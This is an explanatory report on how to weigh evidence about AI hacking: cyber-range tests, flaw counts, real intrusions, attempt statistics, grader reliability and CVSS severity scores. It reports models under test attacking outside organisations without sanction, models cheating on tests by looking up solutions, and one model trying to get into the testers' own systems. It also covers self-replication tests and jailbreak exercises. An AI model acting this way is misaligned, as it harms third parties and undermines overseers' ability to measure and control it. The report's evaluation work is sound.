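# Reporting what AI hacking could do and what it has done: standards of evidence for demonstrations and incidents

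## What gets reported, and how possible harm is taken for actual harm

AI systems can now do much of the work of breaking into computers. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and can then write both. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it run a command, read the result and choose the next command, sometimes for hours without a person's help. Attackers want agents to break into networks, and defenders want them to find a network's weak points before attackers do.

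Companies, government agencies and journalists regularly publish reports about AI hacking, but these reports are evidence of very different things. One may describe the hacking of a practice network that holds nobody's data, while another describes an intruder reading a company's customer files. Readers who confuse the two will misjudge how much damage AI hacking has done or could do.

### Four kinds of report

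One kind of report describes a test in a simulated network, which security people call a cyber range. Such a test is a capability demonstration, a test or showcase meant to show what an AI system can do in attacking computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds these ranges. The newest result is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, that no security team was watching, and that a setup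 error gave the model a head start.

Another kind of report counts the flaws that an AI has found in real software. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, a notice from the country's cyber security agency, says that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Once a flaw is public, it may get an entry in the CVE catalogue. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that the catalogue holds one record for each flaw, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. A flaw can have a CVE number whether or not an attacker has ever used it.

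Counts easily lose their qualifications, even in careful reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states in its executive summary that an AI agent in a competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". According to its chapter on cyberattacks, the organisers had planted those vulnerabilities in the software, and one system found 77% of them. It also found some unplanned ones, but nobody can give a percentage for those because nobody knows how many there were.

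Other reports describe intrusions into real systems. ABC News' *'A concern to all': Should you worry about autonomous AI hacks?* (2026) recounts that in late July and early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that models under test had attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported three intrusions. AISI described its case as "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

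The remaining kind of report describes criminals or states using AI in their attacks. In November 2025, for example, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Usually nobody has all the evidence about such an attack. The developer can read what the attacker typed but may see little of the victim's network, and the victim sees the break-in but often cannot tell whether an AI helped.

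News coverage tends to combine possible and actual harm into one story. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, covered a run of "serious cyber risks and cyber incidents" in October 2026, which some experts had named "Black October". A reader who remembers only that name won't know how many were incidents, such as break-ins, and how many were risks, such as newly discovered flaws that nobody had attacked.

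### From a flaw to harm

Harm from hacking usually comes at the end of a series of steps. Someone finds a flaw in a program, and someone then writes an exploit, which is code or a crafted input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its makers never intended. An attacker runs the exploit against a real target and gains access to a machine or an account. The attacker then looks for passwords and weak settings that give access to other machines. In most attacks, the attacker copies files, locks them for ransom or shuts down a service only after these steps.

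Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A flaw may be in a part of the program that outsiders can't reach, so it can't be usefully exploited. An exploit that works in a laboratory will fail against a company that has already installed the fix. An intruder who gets in may reach only a machine that holds nothing valuable and gives no access to others. Even an intruder with access to the whole network may leave without stealing or changing anything, or may lose that access when the defenders notice.

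In tests, attacks can stop partway. In April 2026 AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The model finished 3 times and averaged 22 steps per run, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. "AI completes most of a corporate hack" and "AI fails to hack company in seven runs out of ten" would both be accurate headlines. The result was soon out of date, as AISI found that a later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs. By December AISI was reporting on Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no way in planted by its designers.

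Some attacks skip steps in the chain, so a missing step doesn't prove that no harm occurred. An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw or an exploit. A clumsy exploit can knock a hospital's booking system offline without giving anyone access to it.

Some of the public argument over AI hacking is about links in the chain from capability to harm that one side has left out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of a swarm of AI agents that could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" and objected that Amodei had not explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would persist, or how it would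 escape law enforcement. It is fair to ask this of any forecast, though the objection doesn't settle whether the forecast is right. Zero Energy, solved some ten weeks later, strengthens the case for the middle of the chain, but it has no bearing on Martin's question about persistence because nobody was trying to remove the models.

### Ten thousand records, or twelve, or none

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent finds a working password for a company's customer database during a test that has gone wrong. The password gives access to 10,000 records. The agent opens 12 of them and copies none.

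The blast radius of an attack is everything it could have reached or damaged with the access it had, whether or not it did. Here that is 10,000 records, and if the password also allowed editing and deleting, the blast radius includes the possible alteration or loss of all 10,000.

Confirmed impact is the access, change, loss or disruption that named evidence shows took place. In this case it is 12 opened records, if the database kept a log and someone has checked it. Without a log, the only confirmed impact is that the agent held the password, and "copied none" is a guess.

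Realized harm is the part of the confirmed impact in which people or organisations lost something, such as money, service or privacy. Twelve customers lost some privacy, and the company lost the hours its staff spent investigating and changing the password, though those hours may not have been totalled.

An editor could put any of these above the story:

- AI hacks database of 10,000 customers
- AI agent opened 12 customer records, company logs show
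- No customer data stolen in AI test mishap

None of the three headlines is false. The database holds records on 10,000 customers, but most people who read the headline with that number will believe that 10,000 people had their data taken. The company's press office would choose "No customer data stolen", and readers of that headline won't learn that an agent looked at 12 people's files and could have looked at the rest. The headline with the 12 describes the event most accurately, but a security manager at another firm that stores passwords just as carelessly needs the 10,000, because the next intruder may open more files. A report can avoid both problems by printing both numbers and labeling them: the agent had a password to 10,000 records and, according to the logs, opened 12 and copied none.

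Real headlines make the same mistake. Benchmark.pl reported the Zero Energy result to Polish readers as *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), or roughly "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". The network was a simulation, so no working British defence was broken. The headline also named ChatGPT, the public product, although AISI had tested the model without its safeguards. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* covered the summer's intrusions more carefully. It said that AI can now hack, "but probably not in the way the headlines suggest", since no model had decided by itself to attack random targets.

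Care in separating possible harm from actual harm can turn into dismissal. In several of the tests in the summer of 2026, models got into other people's systems, so "it was only a test" is a poor summary. Analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed on most of the facts, including that testers had removed safeguards on purpose, but differed on how much to worry. Arun Sundararajan of New York University saw cause for concern, "but not in a science fiction-y way". Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety asked what would happen to a rural hospital if a company as well protected as Hugging Face could not keep the models out. That is a good question about how far the damage could spread, but an answer to it would not be evidence of harm that has already happened.

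### Who uses these reports, and what a mistake costs them

Defenders often have to act before any harm has occurred. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A capability demonstration is the right evidence for this purpose because a network's owner wants to know what an attacker could do next month. But defenders who believe an exaggerated report use scarce staff time on a flaw that nobody can exploit while an easier way in stays open, and those who believe a report that understates the danger leave unfixed one that attackers can exploit.

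*AISN #79* noted that members of the US Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face intrusion (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. Acting on inflated evidence does particular harm in hacking, because a broad restriction on AI tools also takes them away from the people who repair software.

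In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announces a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion that separates what the incident shows from what might follow with more capable agents. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take uncertainty about one as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

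Forecasters and insurers both need to know how often attacks happen, and insurers also need to know what they cost. A forecaster who counts demonstrations as attacks starts from a rate that is far too high, while one who counts only attacks with proven AI involvement starts close to zero, because hardly anyone collects that proof. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gave no rating for the trend in AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, because no available source sorts breaches in that sector by how far AI was involved. It nevertheless considered it likely that both attacks and the use of AI in them had increased. The press has nonetheless reported concern about what Claude Mythos means for banks and their regulators, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Insurers who set prices by how far the damage from an attack could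 spread will charge more than clients will pay, and those who wait for claims to arrive will have sold a year of cover too cheaply.

News outlets that report simulations as break-ins eventually lose credibility. Readers who have seen five such stories may dismiss the sixth, which could be the one with victims. But a newspaper that demands proof of loss before it prints anything will miss the weeks in which a warning would have helped.

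### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world. That finding is now out of date, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called the first known autonomous AI cyberattack, but the review's explanation of why the evidence is weak has held up better.

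Attacks have become more frequent, and attackers do use AI, but the rise could also come from better detection or from something unrelated. Bengio and colleagues therefore judged each type of attack separately. They thought it very likely that AI had contributed to the increase in phishing, where a criminal tricks someone into handing over a password or money, because the task is well within what AI can do and several sources had caught attackers using it. For the theft of data and passwords, they cited a 92.7% rise in the volume of data taken by ten major ransomware families, but concluded that AI's part in the trend was limited and probably secondary. A writer who put the 92.7% figure next to a sentence about AI would give readers the impression that AI was a main cause.

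A further difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the incident reports themselves. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a research review that draws on both companies' disclosures, classes them as "interested-party records rather than audited findings". The two companies' reports cover different events, so they do not corroborate each other.

Tests avoid the problem of cause, since the tester knows which model did the work, but their results can mislead in both directions. A score is too high if the model met the test questions in training, and too low if the model gets stuck where a human partner could quickly have helped or if the testers gave it a poor scaffold. A scaffold is the tools, prompts and surrounding program that let a model act over many steps. Outsiders with better scaffolds have reportedly found more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests did. Most tests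 also measure isolated skills, and a model that does well when it can read source code may do much worse against a system whose code it cannot see. Bengio and colleagues mention one AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals.

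## Reporting a test of an AI's hacking ability

A score on a hacking test depends on the conditions of the test as well as on the AI, and a change in almost any of them can turn a success into a failure. Anyone who reports a score should therefore state the model and version, what scaffold the testers built around it, whether they had switched off its safeguards, what hints it had, how much people helped it, whether anyone was defending the network, how many attempts it made, what the attempts cost, and how the testers checked that it had succeeded.

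### The model, its safeguards and its scaffold

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because versions with the same name can perform differently. AISI's two results for Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" came from different versions. Only the later version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 runs according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

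Safeguards can make an even bigger difference. Anthropic released one of its 2026 models under two names. Selected users got Mythos 5.1, and the general public got Fable 5.1, the same model with filters against hacking requests. In its report on the model, Anthropic says the filters triggered consistently in its hacking tests and passed the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Every hacking score in that report is therefore for Mythos 5.1. Results from July 2026 suggest how wide the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions can be. In a test of writing exploits for Firefox, Anthropic counted 221 working exploits in 250 trials for the earlier Mythos 5, and 22 for Opus 4.8.

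Testers have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they want to know what a model could do for someone who got around them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its tests as run under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled and the open internet available. The report of the result just has to mention it. It matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers simply asked again until it complied, as they recount in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

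The scaffold can supply nearly all of the ability. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it and set a language model to find them. The model has only 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and runs on a laptop. It worked inside a system with several handcrafted parts, including a search for suspicious patterns in the code and a stock of test inputs the researchers had prepared, and that system found all nine flaws. When the researchers removed the handcrafted parts, the model found none if it had to prove a flaw by making the program crash, and two if it only had to point to the right line of code.

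Riegler and colleagues put little weight on the score of 9 out of 9, because they had tuned the system against the same nine flaws over five versions. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers out of comments in the code. The drop from 9 to 0 is the more important finding, though it comes from one small program and one small model. They did not vary the model's size, so the experiment doesn't show how a large model would do without the extra parts. They cite other researchers who tested one model with different scaffolds and found that it passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. A fair headline for the first result would be "System built around a tiny AI finds nine planted flaws in a practice program", rather than "Tiny AI finds every flaw".

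### Hints and human help

In the Firefox test, Anthropic gave each model a set of crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found and told it which kind of crash to start from. The model attacked only one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally contains an intruder. Claude Opus 5 wrote full exploits in 131 of 250 trials, or 52%. In another test, Anthropic gave the same model fully patched open-source programs and no clues about where to find flaws. Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 79% of the targets, but it reached the top grade, control over what the program does next, on only 4 targets from a set of about 830 entry points. The two tests used different software, so the hints don't account for the whole gap. But someone who read only "Claude hacks Firefox half the time" would expect far too much of the model in the second test.

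Human help is easy to overlook because much of it happens before the run that gets reported. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to get past Opus 5's safeguards. The firm's testers spent about 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, using prompts they had written for that task. A story could accurately say that the safeguards "failed", but readers would also want to know about the 100 hours of expert work. Even encouragement can count as help. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, divides the writing of an exploit into 16 graded stages. Opus 5 averaged 9.62 stages when left alone and 10.14 when a program told it to keep trying each time it gave up early.

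### How many attempts, and at what price

Suppose an AI succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs. One run fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, ten runs give 1 − 0.9^10, which is about 65%. More runs raise the chance quickly:

| Success rate per run | At least one success in 1 run | in 10 runs | in 100 runs |
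| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

"The AI broke into the network" could describe a model that nearly always succeeds or one that fails nine times in ten and had ten tries. The chance of succeeding at least once in several runs is the more useful figure when an attacker can retry without being noticed, but the success rate per run is the better guide when the first failure would alert the victim.

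Testers call the "at least once" measure pass@k. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines it as the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in *k* tries at each. Reports often give it alongside ordinary averages. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of challenges and 20 of 22 challenges solved "at least once" on another. The second result is much higher, and part of the difference may come from counting a challenge as solved after a single success.

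The formula works only if every run has the same chance of success and the runs don't affect one another. It gives badly wrong results for an average over different tasks. A model that always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but more tries won't raise that average.

Ten runs also leave a lot of doubt about *p* itself. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A model that failed all ten runs could still have a true rate of 26%, because ten straight failures would then happen about one time in twenty. A difference between 6 and 8 successes in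 ten isn't enough to justify a headline about which model is the better hacker.

The success rate and the cost per run together help show whether an attacker could afford to use a model. AISI estimated that one full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. If *p* is the success rate, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average for each success, so a model that cost $85 a run and succeeded 10% of the time would cost about $850 per success. V4-Pro typically got less far than the other two models, so its cheaper runs are not necessarily better value. AISI used advertised prices and notes that the actual cost of running the open models may differ.

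### How the testers checked success

Some hacking tests are easy to check because the testers hide a secret file that the model can read only if its attack works. Judging whether a written answer would help an attacker is much harder, and testers often give that job to another language model. A second experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows how badly this grading can fail.

Researchers used five copies of the same small model to try to get past the safeguards of two larger ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and obtain instructions for explosives, a phishing email, and help with breaking into a computer system. Each copy tried each request once in each of 15 rounds, for 225 attacks per target. The larger models then graded each other's answers. GPT-4o rated Claude Sonnet 4 as compromised in 90 of the attacks (40%). One of the researchers read all 90 answers and found none with concrete steps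 that a person could use to cause harm. GPT-4o had often counted refusals as successful attacks because they followed the format the attacker had specified. For GPT-4o's own answers, Claude Sonnet 4 put the rate of compromise at 61%, and human review put it at 46%.

A buyer who rejected every model with an automatic score above 30% would have turned down both without learning how different they were. The zero came from one person who read each answer once and did not log the decisions, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. Three automatic graders that used a published scoring guide put Claude Sonnet 4 at between 1.9% and 11.6%. All three rated GPT-4o as far worse, so the ranking is more certain than the zero. Both models were out of date by mid-2026, and Riegler and colleagues expect only the gap between the two ways of scoring to carry over to newer models.

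They call their human-checked figure the "Effective Harm Rate", an unfortunate name because the figure counts answers containing usable instructions. Nobody used the instructions on anyone, so the figure measures capability. A reporter would be wrong to write that GPT-4o "caused harm in 46% of attacks".

Retrieving a hidden secret shows that an attack worked, but not which flaw it used. In ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face intrusion, a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit and bring back a secret. Models sometimes get the secret through a different flaw, so a second check decides whether the attack used the intended one. Anthropic discloses in its July results that the judge in this check was always the same model as the one under test. The count of *intended* exploits therefore depends on a model's assessment of itself.

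In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest for searching the internet for solutions. Another model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems after a setup mistake had made its task impossible. A model that looks up the answer passes without showing the skill being tested, though it may have shown a more worrying one. Reports should state whether the model had internet access and whether anyone read the records of the successful runs.

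### What AISI's simulated networks show

AISI's ranges are the best-known tests of whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. A later range, "Doing Life", is similar but adds basic protection, such as antivirus software on every machine. The results so far give a rough history of 2026:

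| Reported | Model | Range | Runs that finished | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |
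| July | Claude Opus 5, early version | The Last Ones | 8 of 10 | Anthropic, quoting AISI |
| July | Claude Opus 5, early version | Doing Life | none; best run reached step 22 of 23 | Anthropic, quoting AISI |
| By December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run | AISI |

In July no model AISI had tested could finish "Doing Life". By December two models had solved the harder "Zero Energy". A claim such as "no AI can beat a hardened network" needs a date because it may be wrong within months.

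AISI acknowledges the limits of its ranges, which are small and have no active defenders. Software on the July ranges recorded suspicious activity, but nobody acted on the records, so a noisy attack had no consequences for the model. The model started with access to the network and a stated goal, so it didn't have to choose a victim or find a way in. The designers of "The Last Ones" had also built a path through it. AISI concluded from the July results that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access, and each of those qualifications matches a feature of the test.

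Reports of failures need the same care. Mythos Preview could not finish the Cooling Tower range in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment, so, as AISI pointed out, the result did not necessarily mean that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

An accurate one-sentence report on Kimi K3 would be "Kimi K3 finished a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network once in ten tries, starting from inside the network." A security manager could act on that sentence, but not on the shorter "Chinese AI can hack companies".

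### Rewriting a claim about self-replication

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested self-replication, in which an AI copies itself onto another computer. The target machines were deliberately insecure. A short summary such as "AI can hack computers and copy itself" omits this, so it sounds like a claim about any computer, including the reader's.

A version that stays within the evidence would be: "In a test, AI agents broke into computers that researchers had deliberately made insecure, and copied themselves onto them." It leaves out "can" because readers take that word to cover conditions that nobody tested. The study is still worth reporting because it tests whether an AI can link the break-in and the copying together, and it is fair to test that on easy targets first. But it can't establish how many real machines are as weak as the ones in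 the test, or whether a copy would survive once the owner started looking for it. Whether a model would try this without being told to is a separate question, and the report should include what the researchers told the model to do.

### Borrowing a standard from biology and chemistry

*STREAM (ChemBio)* already provides a standard for reporting tests of whether AI can help with biological and chemical weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society. It covers what a test is meant to show about a threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, how well the model did, how its results compare with those of people or another baseline, and what the testers conclude. A high mark on STREAM means that a report is clear, even if the test it describes is poor.

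Much of STREAM applies unchanged to hacking tests. A report that follows it states the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, and both average and best results, which would prevent most of the confusion over attempts. It also states whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders, and how far the human graders agreed with one another. Riegler and colleagues would meet the first of these two requirements but not the second, since they had only one human grader. Another useful requirement is to state what result would have shown that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Testers of hacking ability should state this before the test, because otherwise they can always blame the model's failure on the setup.

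Other STREAM items need adapting for hacking tests. STREAM calls for a human baseline, and for hacking the natural one is how long an expert would take. The report should say whether that time was measured or estimated. For its set of short hacking tasks, AISI timed people on just over a third and used expert estimates for the rest. STREAM also calls for an example question with the model's answer, which in a hacking test could show readers how to carry out an attack. To avoid this, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement. Anthropic did something similar when it printed AISI's findings on Opus 5 word for word.

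McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be "relatively straightforward" to extend STREAM to cybersecurity. Most of the work would be straightforward, but they designed STREAM for sets of questions, which involve no defender. Its summary checklist has no separate line for whether anyone defended the network, whether alarms had consequences, where in the network the model started, or how much computing it could use. A hacking version would need all of these, along with a line on cheating.

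### Do tests overstate the danger or understate it?

Many security professionals object that tests overstate an AI's hacking ability, because people and software defend real networks. AISI accepts this point about its own ranges, and wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Tests on real software also support the objection. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems with no planted flaws. The model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level.

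Many real networks are badly defended, however. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that it says are common in practice, such as outdated software and reused passwords. Some tests do include a form of defence. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has monitoring that responds to an attack and simulated employees who vary in how alert they are. Anthropic found that Opus 5 completed 34% of a nine-challenge selection from it, and Mythos 5 completed 47%. Neither model succeeded reliably, but the results are evidence that having an active defence isn't always enough to stop them.

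The opposite objection is that testers don't get the best out of a model. The clearest example is the amount of computing they allow. AISI limits how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) an agent may use on a task, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* examines the effect of raising that limit. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to tasks of about 14 hours. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have recorded every model as failing.

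The limit on computing affects trends as well as scores, because newer models gain more from extra computing. Across the past year's models, progress looked about 60% faster with the larger budget. AISI therefore recommends publishing a curve of results at several budgets, and treating a score as a minimum if the curve is still rising when the test stops. Extra computing doesn't help on every task, and on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking by running an exploit to see whether it works.

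Both objections can be right about the same test. A small budget makes the score understate what the model could do on that network, while the lack of defenders makes it overstate what would happen on a better-protected one. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, so a range result can safely be called a "lower bound" only for networks like the range. Risk models that use test scores as inputs need a separate correction for each error.

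Testers can measure the effect of more computing by paying for longer runs. Defenders are harder to simulate. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. No security team was watching Zero Energy in December either, so its results do little to test the objection about defenders.

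## What severity scores measure and what they leave out

A report that an AI has found a flaw in real software often gives the flaw a severity score, such as 9.8 out of 10. The score usually comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines eight judgements about the flaw itself. It doesn't measure the damage the flaw has done or will do, although many readers take it that way. An analyst can make all eight judgements before anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

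### How a base score is built

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports the teams who respond to computer security incidents. FIRST released version 4.0 in 2023, but version 3.1, from 2019, is still the most widely used. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives the method for calculating the base score, the number that most reports quote.

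The analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. Three describe what a successful attack does to confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) and availability (keeping the system running). The last, scope, records whether the damage can cross a security boundary, as when an attacker breaks out of a browser's sandbox.

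Each value has a fixed weight. These are the weights when the damage stays inside the boundary:

| Metric | Weights |
| --- | --- |
| Attack vector (AV) | network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | none 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A), each | high 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

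The formula then has two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

A flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can use it over the internet, at will, with no login and no help from a user, and it gives complete control of the program and its data. All three impacts are high, so the impact part is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. The exploitability part is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. They add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If a user has to click on something first, the last weight drops from 0.85 to 0.62, exploitability falls to 2.84, and the score is 8.8. FIRST labels scores from 9.0 upwards "Critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "High", so requiring a click also changes the label from "Critical"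 to "High".

Very different flaws can get the same score. A flaw that lets an attacker read all the data but change nothing can score 7.5, and so can one that only lets an attacker crash the program. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector string, a line of abbreviations that records all eight choices behind the score, but news reports nearly always leave the string out.

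The specification doesn't explain why the multipliers are 6.42 and 8.22. They were chosen to fit expert judgements. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) recount in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that FIRST's experts sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels, and hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that would reproduce the sorting. To check the equation, Mell and colleagues had 12 of the experts compare 66 common types of flaw in pairs. The official scores were on average 0.13 points away from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined judgements, and never more than 0.40 away. The equation evidently reflects the experts' judgements, as its makers intended. But the experts were judging descriptions of flaws, so their agreement with the scores is not evidence about what attackers go on to do.

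### The same score for ten installations or ten million

FIRST puts the number of customers and the money lost in a breach outside the scope of CVSS, so a flaw in a program with ten installations scores the same as an identical flaw in a program with ten million. The base metrics also leave out exploitation, so a flaw's base score does not change when criminals start using it.

A base score is not evidence that an attack's impact has been confirmed or that harm has occurred. It also doesn't measure how far the damage from an attack could spread, because that depends on what the attacked machine holds and what else it connects to, which vary by owner.

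The score also reflects a reasonable worst case. Analysts assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw and how the target is set up. If the attack works only in a particular configuration, they score the program as though it were in that configuration. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, the database's analysts also assume the worst case when a software maker withholds details, so a flaw can score high partly because little is known about it.

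### The metrics that most scores leave out

CVSS has always had additional metrics that bring a score closer to real conditions. In version 3.1, "temporal" metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether exploit code exists, and "environmental" metrics cover the place where the software runs. If an official fix is available and no exploit code is known, the 9.8 in the example becomes 8.5.

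The environmental metrics can lower the score much further. Suppose a company runs the flawed program on a machine that an attacker can reach only from the same local network, and losing the machine or its data would do the company little harm. Rating the machine's importance as low halves each impact weight, which reduces the impact part to 4.02, and the restricted access reduces exploitability to 2.84. The company's own score for the flaw is then 6.9, or "Medium". This is consistent with the general score of 9.8 because it applies only to the flaw on that machine.

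Version 4.0 keeps the environmental metrics and replaces the temporal ones with a threat metric, which records whether attackers have used the flaw or whether exploit code is public. It also has supplemental metrics, covering safety and ease of recovery among other things, that don't affect the score. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) reports that scores now come with labels: CVSS-B for base metrics only, CVSS-BT with threat added, CVSS-BE with environment added, and CVSS-BTE with both. FIRST wanted the labels to "reinforce the concept that CVSS is not just the Base score".

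The default settings in CVSS v4.0 can mislead. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), an unset threat or environmental metric takes the value that gives the highest severity. As a practitioner's guide by anpa1200 points out, someone who scores 500 flaws without setting the threat metric has scored all 500 as if attackers were already using them. A high CVSS-B score therefore partly reflects an assumption about attacks, which should not be reported as a finding.

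Published scores seldom go beyond the base metrics, though an exact rate is hard to find. FIRST's 2019 specification describes publishing only those as typical, and the National Vulnerability Database does not supply the others by default, although it offers online calculators for them. Software makers have a good reason to leave out the environmental metrics, since they can't know how each customer has set up its network. But a public body could fill in the threat metric for everyone, and a score without it is missing information that somebody may well have.

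### Other ways to rank flaws

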